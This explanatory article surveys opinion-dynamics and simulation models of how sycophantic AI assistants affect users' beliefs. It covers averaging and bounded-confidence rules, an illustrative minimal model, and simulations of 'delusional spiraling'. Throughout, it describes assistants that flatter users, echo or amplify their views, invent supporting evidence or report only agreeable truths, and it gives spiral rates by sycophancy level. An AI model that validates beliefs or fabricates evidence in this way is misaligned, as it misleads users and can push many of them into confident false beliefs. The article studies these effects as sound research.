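# Simulation models of populations that consult belief-validating AI assistants

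## What the models represent and how they measure opinion

Sycophancy in an AI assistant is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the evidence warrants. The assistants discussed here are chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to reply to what a person types. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) cite earlier work to attribute part of this tendency to a stage of training in which people rate a model's replies and the developer trains the model to produce replies like the highly rated ones. If raters favour replies that agree with them, the training rewards agreement. The result is a belief-validating assistant, one whose replies lean towards the view the user already holds.

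How often AI assistants validate users' beliefs varies widely with the model and the test, but studying a single conversation cannot show how even a slight bias would affect a population. Suppose each conversation moves a person one per cent further from a neutral position. The person would not notice one such shift, and an experimenter would struggle to detect it. After a hundred conversations, with nothing to offset them, the person would be 2.7 times as far from neutral as at the start. Many millions of people now talk to assistants regularly, and the population could split into camps, drift together to one extreme, or settle on a common view. The size of the bias alone does not determine which of these happens, because people also talk to each other and hold on to their earlier views.

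Researchers use opinion dynamics, the study of rules by which people change their opinions in response to others and of the patterns those rules produce. Some models are short equations that can be solved on paper. Others are agent-based models, in which a program stores an opinion for each of many simulated individuals and applies a stated rule every time one of them has a conversation. After many rounds, the researcher examines the resulting pattern of opinions across the population. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, a widely used 2002 paper by Hegselmann and Krause, explains why simulation is often unavoidable. When the weight that people give each other depends on their current opinions, the equations become nonlinear, the usual matrix methods fail, and exact results are hard to get. A simulation shows the consequences of a rule but not whether people obey it, and the field has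 little evidence on that question.

### From an opinion to a number

Most models represent an opinion as a point on a line. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), lists the common formats: a yes or no, the five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the 0 to 10 scale of the European Social Survey, and continuous intervals such as 0 to 1 or −1 to +1. On the −1 to +1 scale, 0 is neutral, the sign shows which side a person is on, and the distance from 0 shows how strong their view is. A rule by which an assistant pushes people further in the direction they already lean needs a neutral point to define that direction, whereas a rule by which people average their opinions works the same wherever the zero lies.

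When a claim is either true or false, modellers often represent a person's opinion of it as a probability, such as 0.5 for someone who has no idea and 0.95 for someone who is nearly sure. Many then convert the probability P to log-odds, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.73 becomes about 1, and 0.95 becomes about 2.9. This is convenient because independent pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale, and the scale has no upper or lower limit.

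The same change in opinion can widen the gap between two people when measured in log-odds and narrow it when measured in probabilities. Suppose two people both believe a claim, one with log-odds of 1 and the other with log-odds of 3, and conversations with an assistant double both figures. In log-odds, the gap between them grows from 2 to 4. In probabilities, the first person goes from 0.73 to 0.88 and the second from 0.95 to just under 1, so the gap shrinks from 0.22 to 0.12.

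### Six people, five patterns

The table shows the opinions of six hypothetical people on the scale from −1 to +1, at the start and in four states into which the population might change. Spread is how far opinions lie from the population's average, computed here as the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance). Shared lean is how far that average lies from neutral. Extremity is how far a person's opinion lies from neutral in either direction, and the table gives the mean for the six people.

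| State | Opinions | Shared lean | Spread | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Moderate camps | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Extreme camps | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One-sided drift | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Agreement near neutral | −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

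Convergence means that the spread of opinions shrinks, and the one-sided drift and the agreement near neutral fit that definition equally well. But extremity has doubled in the one-sided drift and nearly vanished in the agreement near neutral. Readers therefore cannot distinguish these two outcomes if a study reports only spread, or distinguish the one-sided drift from the extreme camps if it reports only extremity.

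Polarization, in the sense of division into separated camps, is harder to catch in a number. Between the start and the moderate camps the population has plainly divided into two blocs with nobody between them, yet the spread has gone down slightly and extremity has not moved. Starnini and colleagues give a family of measures, due to the economists Esteban and Ray, that can register the change:

(2^(1+α) / L) × Σ pᵢ^(1+α) pⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

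Here pᵢ is the share of people who hold opinion xᵢ, L is the length of the scale, the sum runs over all pairs of opinions, and α sets how much extra weight goes to people who have many others at their own position. With α = 0, the measure is the average distance between two people, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Whether the measure rises or falls depends on α. Between the start and the moderate camps, it falls from 0.49 to 0.40 with α = 0 but rises from 0.16 to 0.40 with α = 1.

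According to Starnini and colleagues, scholars agree that full consensus is the least polarized state and that two equal groups at opposite ends of the scale are the most polarized, but they have no single accepted measure for the states in between. The meaning of "polarization" also varies. Psychologists speak of "group polarization" when the members of a deliberating group all move to a more extreme view on the same side, which is one-sided drift rather than division. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, use "polarization" for any settled state short of consensus, so five people at 0.1 and one at 0.2 would count as polarized.

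The average squared distance from neutral equals the square of the spread plus the square of the shared lean. So if assistants increase this average, they must increase the spread, the size of the shared lean, or both. Much of the disagreement between models of AI assistants is about which of these increases.

Batista and Griffiths derive a case in which a sycophantic assistant spreads users' beliefs apart without changing their average. Each simulated user has several hypotheses about how something works, picks one with a probability equal to their belief in it, and mentions it to the assistant. The assistant responds with examples generated as though that hypothesis were true. The user mistakes these for independent evidence and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. The average belief across users doesn't change, because the examples reflect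 only what users already believed, but each user who stays with the same hypothesis becomes steadily surer of it. If everyone begins at even odds between two hypotheses, about half end up convinced of one and half of the other, while the population's average belief remains at one half, no closer to the truth.

### Averaging, attachment and limited trust

The classic rules of opinion dynamics describe how people influence each other and do not include AI assistants. The newer models reuse these rules to represent influence between people.

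The statistician Morris DeGroot set out the best known of them in 1974. Each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everybody's current opinions:

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)

The weight aᵢⱼ is how much person i heeds person j, and each person's weights add up to 1. The usual outcome is consensus, which Hegselmann and Krause show happens exactly when, after enough rounds, any two people both put some weight, directly or through others, on a common third person. In the simplest version, everyone closes the same fraction c of the gap to the population average in each round (the peer pull). The average stays the same, and the spread is multiplied by 1 − c each round. With c at 0.1, the spread among the six people in the starting population falls from 0.43 to 0.15 in ten rounds.

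Real communities do not reliably agree, and the psychologist Robert Abelson complained as early as 1964 that models of this class nearly always end in universal agreement. He wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get two camps out of them. One answer is attachment to an original view. In the rule of Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, a person gives a weight gᵢ to the opinion they started with and only the remainder to social influence:

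xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)[aᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)]

The weight gᵢ pulls a person back towards their starting opinion. Opinions move closer together but generally settle at different points. Hegselmann and Krause repeat an example with four people who start at 25, 25, 75 and 85, the third of whom never changes opinion. Under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, they end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. If the other three had no attachment to their starting opinions, all four would end at 75. If all six people in the table had g = 0.1 and a peer pull of 0.1, a little over half of their original spread would remain permanently.

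Limited trust is another answer. Under bounded confidence, people heed only opinions within a set distance of their own. Two groups introduced the idea independently around 2000, as Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, records. In the Hegselmann-Krause version, all people move at the same time, each to the plain average of the opinions within distance ε of their own:

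xᵢ(t+1) = average of all xⱼ(t) with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

In the version by Guillaume Deffuant and his co-authors, two people meet at random and, if their opinions differ by less than a threshold d, each moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ[xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)], and the same for j with the roles reversed

The threshold largely determines the pattern of opinions. *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, by Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, reports that a high threshold brings everyone to an average opinion, while a low one leaves several clusters. The six people show the same pattern under the Hegselmann-Krause rule. With ε = 0.3, the starting population splits after two rounds into three people at −0.4 and three at +0.4, which are the moderate camps in the table. The two groups then no longer influence each other. With ε = 0.7, all six people are at 0 after three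 rounds.

Under all these rules, each new opinion is an average of opinions that somebody already holds or once held, so nobody can become more extreme than the most extreme person at the start. Bounded confidence can split a population of moderates into camps, but it cannot turn any of them into extremists. Adding a belief-validating assistant as one more voice in the average does not change this. If the assistant returns the user's own opinion, averaging the two leaves that opinion unchanged, and the most the assistant can do is dilute what other people contribute. Starnini and colleagues compare three basic ways in which a message may change an opinion: the person moves towards it, moves away from it, or takes a step in whichever direction from neutral it points. A person who hears their own view repeated becomes more extreme only under the third, which they call directional updating.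 Any model in which validation radicalizes people therefore has to include something like this step, and the case for the model depends largely on the evidence that people update this way.

### Biased assimilation

A rule that weighs evidence unevenly was available well before chatbots. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave people with opposing views the same mixed evidence, and both sides came away more extreme. People accepted the findings that suited them and picked holes in the rest, a pattern known as biased assimilation. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013), in *Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization*, turned it into an update rule. Opinions run from 0 to 1, with one half as neutral. A person at x who meets sources with an average opinion s, and gives no extra weight to their own current opinion, moves to

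x(t+1) = xᵇs / [xᵇs + (1 − x)ᵇ(1 − s)]

The exponent b measures the bias. At b = 0 the person adopts s and the rule reduces to DeGroot's averaging. As b increases, people give more weight to support for the position they already favour and less to support for the other side.

The formula is much simpler in log-odds, where the person's new log-odds are b times the old ones, plus the log-odds of s. When b is above 1, every round magnifies what the person already believed, and nearly everyone goes to one extreme or the other even if the sources are perfectly balanced. When b is below 1, the old opinion fades and the person settles at a fixed point more extreme than the sources. For example, with s at 0.6 and b at 0.5, the person settles at 0.69.

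Dandekar and colleagues then connected people in two equal groups, one starting above one half and the other the same distance below, with ties more common within groups than between them. Sociologists call this preference for similar company homophily, and h measures it as the ratio of tie density within groups to tie density between them. If b is at least 1, one group goes to 1 and the other to 0. If b is below 2/(h + 1), everybody meets at one half. In between, the groups settle at two distinct positions, which can be extreme. With h = 3 and b = 0.7, the formula puts them at roughly 0.97 and 0.03. With b = 0, no amount of homophily makes disagreement along the network's ties grow, which counts against the common claim that like-minded company is enough to polarize a society.

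Whether a process counts as polarizing can depend on how one measures disagreement. Dandekar and colleagues add up the squared differences in opinion between people who have a tie, and call a process polarizing if the total rises. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) discuss this measure more fully in a preprint of the same work, *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, and concede that two hostile blocs with few ties between them would score low on it. They also try stricter definitions, one of which requires every step to move people away from the average. Under these, DeGroot's rule is neither polarizing nor depolarizing from one step to the next. When people are strongly biased, with b of at least 1, the process on the two-group network is polarizing by every definition they consider.

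The 2013 paper also covers three simplified recommendation algorithms, which suggest books to people based on what they and others own. Two of them polarize only people who are already biased in what they accept. The third, which always recommends the most relevant item, also polarizes unbiased people.

A belief-validating assistant resembles that last algorithm more than it resembles a balanced set of sources. In the biased-assimilation formula, s equals x when the source mirrors the user, so each round multiplies the user's log-odds by 1 + b. The threshold at 1 therefore disappears, and any positive bias makes opinions more extreme. For example, a person at 0.7 with a bias of 0.1 moves to 0.52 after one round with a balanced source, but to 0.90 after ten rounds with a mirroring source.

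## A minimal model: when agreement drives people apart and when it does not

In models of biased assimilation, the distortion comes from people, who weigh evidence unevenly. The model below instead puts the distortion in the assistant and has people simply average what they hear, so the consequences are simple enough to work out by hand. It is an original illustration, not a published model, and its numbers are arbitrary.

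An opinion x runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. In each step, a person has one conversation with an assistant and some contact with other people. The assistant replies at k times the person's own position, and the person moves a fraction b of the way towards the reply. (This b is not the exponent of biased assimilation.) If k is 1.2 and b is 0.1, someone at 0.5 hears a case for 0.6 and moves to 0.51. The conversation shifts the person by b(kx − x), so it moves them away from neutral by the fraction

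p = b(k − 1)

This is the net push. The person also closes a fraction c of the gap to the population average, which is the peer pull. The full rule is

new x = x + px + c(average − x)

and a cap stops opinions at −1 and 1.

Averaging both sides over the whole population removes the peer term, because people's gaps to the average add up to zero. What remains is

new average = (1 + p) × average

Subtracting this from the rule for one person gives

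new deviation from the average = (1 + p − c) × old deviation

Until someone reaches the cap, each step multiplies the shared lean by 1 + p and the spread by 1 + p − c. If p is below 0, both shrink and people converge near neutral. If p is between 0 and c, the spread shrinks while everyone drifts towards one extreme. If p is above c, both grow. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) tracks the variance of opinions and their average distance from neutral separately, and these move in opposite directions during a one-sided drift.

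### Moderating, echoing and amplifying

An assistant can take the user's side in every conversation and still have a negative p. At k = 0.8, it agrees but tones the view down. At k = 1, it echoes the view, and above 1 it amplifies the view. The table uses b = 0.1 and c = 0.05 and starts from the six people of the previous section, each moved 0.1 to the right, to −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Their shared lean is 0.10 and their spread is 0.43.

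| k | Reply to a person at 0.5 | p | Lean after 15 steps | Spread after 15 steps | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.15 | all at neutral |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | all at 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.27 | all at 1 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.50 | all at 1 |

The drift at k = 1.2 is easy to miss early on. After 15 steps, the spread has fallen by more than a third and the lean has hardly moved, so the population would appear in a survey to be settling on a moderate view, but after about 120 steps everyone is at 1.

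At k = 1.6, the net push exceeds the peer pull and the spread grows at first, but these six people don't split. The lean grows by 6 per cent a step and the spread by 1 per cent, so the lean doubles relative to the spread about every 14 steps. By step 40, the last person on the negative side has crossed neutral, and by step 62 all six are at 1. If their average had started at exactly 0, three would have ended at each extreme after about 160 steps. The lean outgrows the spread whenever people pull on each other at all. A net push above c is necessary for a mixed population to divide, but not sufficient.

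### How unequal two camps can be

Suppose two camps have formed anyway, one at 1 and a smaller one at −1. The assistant pushes a member of the smaller camp outwards by p, and everyone else pulls them inwards by c(1 + average). They stay put as long as the outward push is at least as large, which means that the average can be no further from neutral than

(p − c)/c

With p = 0.06 and c = 0.05, a minority at −1 stays there only if the population average is at most 0.2. If a share f of the population is at 1 and the rest are at −1, the average is 2f − 1, so the split lasts only if the larger camp holds at most 60 per cent. In a 70 to 30 split, the minority moves by only 0.01 in the first step, but it crosses neutral after 51 steps and joins the majority at 1 after 73. If p is at least 2c, a minority of any size stays at −1.

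The 60 to 40 limit assumes that replies can go off the scale. At k = 1.6, for example, the reply to someone at 0.8 would be 1.28. If replies are also limited to between −1 and 1, the largest average at which two camps can last falls to (p − c)/(kc), or 0.125, and the most unequal lasting split is about 56 to 44. Two equal camps would then settle at 0.67 and −0.67 rather than at the extremes.

### When an echo matters

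A pure echo has a net push of zero, so opinions change only through contact with other people. It can still affect the population if talking to the assistant replaces talking to people, because that lowers c. At c = 0.05, the spread halves every 13.5 steps. If assistants replace half of the contact between people, c falls to 0.025 and the spread takes about 27 steps to halve.

That is only a delay, but the effect becomes permanent if something keeps creating new disagreement. Suppose news and personal experience shift each person's belief by an independent random amount in every step. The spread of beliefs then settles where peer contact removes disagreement as fast as these shifts add it, and halving c makes the settled spread about 1.4 times as wide.

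Displacement also makes an amplifying assistant more divisive. With p at 0.02, the spread shrinks when c is above 0.02 and grows when c is below it. With p at 0.06, only nearly equal camps last when c is 0.05, but a minority of any size lasts when c is halved to 0.025. At c = 0, any positive push widens the spread until people reach the ends of the scale. According to *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), earlier models of "delusional spiraling", in which a chatbot draws a user into a false belief step by step, include no influence other than the chatbot, so any positive push has this effect in them even without displacement.

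An echo does make people more extreme if they treat agreement as evidence, as the simulated users of Batista and Griffiths do. For these users, p is positive even at k = 1. Only experiments on people can determine the sign and size of p. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), for instance, measures whether conversations with an AI move two groups that started with opposite leanings further apart or closer together.

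### Similar conditions in the literature

Control engineers have derived the same arithmetic for machines that must agree on a common value. *Consensus of Homogeneous Agents with General Linear Dynamics under Switching Communication Networks* (2022) finds that units that each grow at their own fixed rate while pulling on one another agree on a value that grows exponentially, which is the one-sided drift. *Discrete-Time Consensus Networks* (2021) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for agreement that, for the rule above, requires 1 + p − c to be less than 1.

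On a network, the condition has to hold for the disagreement that contact reduces most slowly, which is usually disagreement between groups with few ties. Suppose two groups of equal size each have a share q of their contact with the other group. Each step multiplies the distance between the group averages by 1 + p − 2qc. With complete mixing, q is one half and the groups move apart when p is above c, as before. With q = 0.1, they move apart when p is above 0.01. At k = 1.2, p is 0.02, so the groups move apart while the members of each group grow more alike, although a fully mixed population using the same assistant would converge. Separation alone still does not drive apart people who simply average their views. *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model* (2026) makes the same point.

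These conditions match the threshold that Dandekar and colleagues found for biased assimilation. If ties are h times as dense within groups as between them, the share of contact outside the group is q = 1/(h + 1). The two groups in the minimal model then move apart when p/c exceeds 2/(h + 1), and under biased assimilation they keep disagreeing when the bias exponent reaches 2/(h + 1). Near neutral, if people put no weight on their own current opinion beyond the bias, biased assimilation reduces to the minimal model with c = 1 and p equal to the exponent.

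Further from neutral, the minimal model and biased assimilation differ. Under biased assimilation with an exponent below 1, the groups can settle short of the extremes, because a mixed circle of acquaintances supplies only limited support, with log-odds no greater than log h. In the minimal model, the push grows in proportion to extremity and only the cap stops it. The theorem of Dandekar and colleagues also assumes that the two groups start at equal distances from neutral, which keeps the average at neutral throughout. A population that already agrees drifts to the extreme under the biased assimilation rule with any positive exponent, just as it does in the minimal model with any positive p.

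These outcomes can also arise without a net push from an assistant. Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, simulated 1,000 people whose opinions fade to neutral unless others reinforce them. People on the same side make each other more extreme. Everyone ends at neutral unless the strength of social influence, the average number of contacts and the "controversialness" of the issue (how strongly even moderate people influence others) multiply to more than about 1. Above that value, people who choose their contacts at random all end up on one side. Two camps appear only when people prefer contacts with similar opinions. These camps are temporary, but their expected lifetime rises at least exponentially with the strength of the preference. In the minimal model, camps can last without this preference because each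 person has a private assistant that keeps amplifying their view whatever the majority thinks.

Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2020), in *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity*, prove a more general result. In their model, people reinforce their own opinions, resist change and influence one another, and the influence levels off as opinions become stronger. Neutrality becomes unstable once people's attention to these influences passes a threshold. The threshold is higher the more people resist change and lower the more they reinforce their own opinions. Just above the threshold, people who cooperate all take the same side, while people who compete, meaning they move away from each other's views, typically take opposite sides. Likewise, in the minimal model, the lean starts to grow at a lower p than the spread does when c is positive. If c were negative, so that people moved away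 from the average, the spread would grow faster than the lean.

In this literature, users described as becoming more alike may be moving apart. Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, model a recommendation system in which users reinforce their own tastes and the system also takes account of their friends' tastes. They prove that users become homogeneous, but only for the case with the social part switched off. In that case, each round multiplies a user's taste for a category of items by a constant above 1, as in the minimal model with c = 0, and the distances between users grow. Their proof shows a rise in the inner product of two users' tastes, a measure of similarity that increases when both users become more extreme in the same direction. By this measure, two people who move from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.8 become more alike, although the distance between them doubles.

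### What the model leaves out

The assistant in the minimal model has no opinions of its own, but language models can favour one side. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the meaning. One of them, Google's Gemma 3, shifted posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism. The minimal model can include such a lean by having the assistant reply at kx + a. The spread then behaves as before, but the population drifts away from −a/(k − 1) instead of from neutral. At k = 1.2 and a = 0.02, that point is −0.1, so a population with an average of −0.05 drifts to the positive extreme despite its initial negative leaning.

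Tsirtsis and colleagues derive something similar for an AI that sits between people and rewrites what they say to each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, an opinion x reaches others as mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the position the AI treats as neutral and m is less than 1. This weakens the influence of peers by the factor m, a close relative of displacement, and adds what they call an "invisible neighbor" who always holds opinion ν. People also keep a weight λ on their original opinion. If λ is the same for everyone and people's total influence on each other is balanced, the eventual shift in the average opinion is the shift from a single rewriting of everybody's original opinion, multiplied by

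(1 − λ)/[λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, the multiplier is about 1.6. Because m cannot exceed 1, their AI always draws opinions towards ν, so the model cannot produce the growing spread that an amplifying assistant causes.

The minimal model also relies on linear averaging, in which people are pulled most strongly by those who disagree with them most, a feature Bizyaeva and colleagues call paradoxical. This affects the limit for unequal camps, because members of a minority at −1 give way only under the pull of people at the opposite extreme. If they discounted such distant opinions, much smaller minorities could last. The model also leaves out the baseline pull towards people's original opinions, people who don't use assistants, and assistants whose replies change with their users' beliefs, such as the one in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026).

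Everyone in the model also has the same k, b and c, so people's opinions stay in the same order, and the lean and the spread fairly describe what happens to individuals. They may not if influences vary from person to person. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) analyses a recommendation system that picks one item at random for each user and then keeps repeating it. In its example, the recommended positions have the same bell-shaped distribution as the users' initial opinions. As users' attachment to their initial opinions approaches zero, each user's final opinion approaches the position the system picked. In that limit, the distribution of opinions is the same as at the start, so a survey would show no change, although the average squared shift per person is twice the variance of opinions.

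## Simulations of many separate users

The minimal model takes the net push as given, while another group of models derives it from how a person interprets replies. These models simulate thousands of people who each talk only to a chatbot, and calculate the share who end up confident of something false. Much of this work responds to reports of delusional spiraling, also called "AI psychosis". In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) cite almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, and conclude that a spiral does not require a gullible user.

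### A hundred rounds with a chatbot

The simulated user faces a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at even odds. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, comparable to the day's headlines. Each supports the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5.
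3. The chatbot decides what to report. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives whatever report would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, and invents one if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user's confidence in the false answer reached 99 per cent at any point.

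One update is easy to do by hand. Suppose the first reply supports the false answer. The user thinks that such a reply has probability 0.6 if the false answer is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, so her belief in the false answer becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

The reply multiplies the odds by 1.5. A second such reply raises her belief to 0.69, and a reply on the other side returns it to 0.6. Her belief depends only on how many more replies favour one side than the other. She passes 99 per cent, or odds of 99 to 1, when the false side leads by 12 replies, because 1.5 to the power 12 is about 130.

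So each conversation is a random walk, one step per reply. If the user's belief in the false answer is q, the next reply supports that answer with probability

πq + 0.4(1 − π)

because a sycophantic reply backs whatever she said, and she states the false answer a fraction q of the time. The table gives the share of users who would ever reach 99 per cent confidence in the false answer if the conversation never ended. The figures are an exact solution of this walk, not the published simulation results. Stopping after 100 rounds gives somewhat lower figures, because some users would have crossed the line later. The last column is for a chatbot that can only choose among true statements.

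| Sycophancy rate π | Chatbot that can invent evidence | Chatbot limited to true statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

The simulations agree with the first column. Chandra and colleagues report a rate close to zero for an impartial chatbot, a significantly higher rate at π = 0.1 and above, and a rate of one half at π = 1. There, the replies carry no information about the world, so which answer the user comes to believe is random. Konigsberg (2026) reran the model in *The Sycophancy Externality* with 50 rounds and 5,000 users per setting, and found rates of 44.5 per cent at π = 0.8 and 50.6 per cent at π = 1.

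As a control, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that invents random claims instead of agreeable ones. At π = 1, about 23 per cent of its users would reach 99 per cent confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds, only because they mistake the random claims for evidence. The sycophantic chatbot misleads about twice as many, because each of its replies depends on how the previous one affected the user.

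### When a false belief sustains itself

A false belief starts to reinforce itself when the user holds it firmly enough that the next reply is more likely to support it than not. In this model, that happens when q exceeds 0.4 + 0.1/π, which is 0.53 at π = 0.8, 0.6 at π = 0.5 and 0.9 at π = 0.2.

If π is below 1/6, there is no tipping point. Even a user who is completely convinced of the false answer gets more replies against it than for it, and eventually drifts back. All of the spirals at π = 0.1 are therefore temporary, but the published criterion still counts them as catastrophic because the user's confidence in the false answer reached 99 per cent at some point. The 1/6 threshold depends on how informative the honest replies are. If each piece of evidence supported the truth three times in four instead of three times in five, the false belief could sustain itself only above π = 1/3.

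It is unclear how sycophantic real assistants are in this sense. Chandra and colleagues put π at 50 to 70 per cent as an order of magnitude, citing a 2025 evaluation by Fanous and co-authors. Batista and Griffiths report from the same evaluation that models behaved sycophantically in 58.2 per cent of cases but went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent. Neither number is exactly π, since a sycophantic reply in the simulation ignores the truth entirely. But a π of 58.2 per cent would put users deep in the range where false beliefs last, and 14.7 per cent would put them just outside it.

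### Two remedies

Chandra and colleagues first test a remedy that stops the chatbot from inventing anything. This "factual sycophant" can still choose which of its two true pieces of evidence to mention. If it has one headline about a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and another about a child's severe allergic reaction, it will mention the second to a user who has just voiced doubts about vaccines.

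The restriction helps a great deal, as the last column of the table shows. An undecided user hears the same mix of evidence from a factual sycophant as from an impartial chatbot, because she is equally likely to state either opinion and the biases in the evidence selected for each cancel out. The evidence she hears becomes biased only once she starts to lean toward one opinion, and a false belief can sustain itself only when π is above 5/12. But the rate of spirals still rises with sycophancy, and Chandra and colleagues find a significant increase even at π = 0.1.

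The second remedy is to warn the user. The informed user starts out thinking that every sycophancy rate is equally likely, and uses the replies to infer both which answer is right and how far to trust the chatbot. If she states the false answer, she expects the chatbot to agree with probability 0.8 if that answer is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, averaged over the possible sycophancy rates. Agreement therefore raises her belief in the answer from 0.5 to only 0.53. Disagreement counts as much as it would from a chatbot that is never sycophantic, because a chatbot that can invent evidence always agrees when it is being sycophantic.

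Warned users spiral far less often, but when π is between 0.1 and 0.5 they still do so significantly more often than users of an impartial chatbot. The rate falls when π is 0.6 or higher because the flattery is easy to spot. Users of a very sycophantic chatbot then conclude that it is unreliable and stay near even odds, so the warning prevents a false belief without helping them reach a true one. When Chandra and colleagues combined the remedies, a sycophantic chatbot limited to true statements misled warned users more often than one that could make things up. They suspect that selective truths are harder to detect statistically than fabrications.

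The remaining risk to warned users is small. If a Bayesian user has the right model of the chatbot, her confidence is justified on average, so her chance of ever reaching 99 per cent confidence in the false answer, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considered possible, is at most 1 in 99. In Konigsberg's rerun, the simulated chance stayed below 0.2 per cent at every sycophancy rate. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at scale and quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". Multiplying the simulated risk by the number of real users needs care, because the simulation covers only people who are undecided about one question, discuss it with nobody but the chatbot for 100 rounds, and receive evidence whose strength the modellers chose arbitrarily.

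Chandra and colleagues also argue that an ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well real people can resist the chatbot. That doesn't follow for the unwarned user, who reasons flawlessly but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. A person who gave each reply half the weight would do better at any π below 1, because smaller updates reduce the effect of chance and give the honest replies more time to correct the person's belief, and a person who ignored the chatbot would be immune.

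### Sampling from the user's own hypothesis

In Batista and Griffiths's model, the assistant generates examples as though the user's hypothesis were true, rather than picking the most flattering evidence available. This difference determines whether the population's average belief moves.

Suppose a user gives hypothesis A a probability of 0.6. Examples generated under A support A 60 per cent of the time, and examples generated under the alternative support A 40 per cent of the time. She names A with probability 0.6 and the alternative with probability 0.4, so the example she receives supports A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Her belief then rises to about 0.69 with probability 0.52 or falls to 0.5 with probability 0.48. The probability-weighted average is exactly 0.6, her starting belief.

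Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. The probability of receiving a given example, averaged over the hypotheses the user might name, is the same expression that she divides by when she applies Bayes' rule, so the two cancel and leave her starting belief. The same argument applies in every later round. With an unbiased assistant, the examples come from the real process, so the evidence increasingly favours the hypothesis that best matches that process. When the assistant samples from the user's hypothesis instead, her confidence still grows, but the evidence no longer moves her towards the truth. Their experiment with 557 people largely supported this prediction.

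If everyone in a population starts with a belief of 0.6 in A, then under Batista and Griffiths' rule 60 per cent of them eventually become certain of A and 40 per cent of the alternative. Under Chandra and colleagues' rule with π = 1, about 74 per cent become certain of A. If everyone starts at 0.69, the shares who become certain of A are 69 per cent under the first rule and about 90 per cent under the second. An assistant that always supplies the most supportive evidence therefore moves the population's average belief towards A as well as driving users' beliefs apart.

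Modellers have good reason to vary the starting belief, which Chandra and colleagues keep at even odds in their main simulations. They note that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rate of spirals. Conversely, where a falsehood is already popular, a sycophantic chatbot will make more people certain of it than believed it at the start.

### Sycophancy that adapts and convictions that fade

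The models described so far hold the sycophancy rate constant. According to *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), Gallacher's *When Conformity Becomes Structural* (2026) extends Chandra and colleagues' model by linking an AI's sycophancy and its user's overconfidence in one feedback loop.

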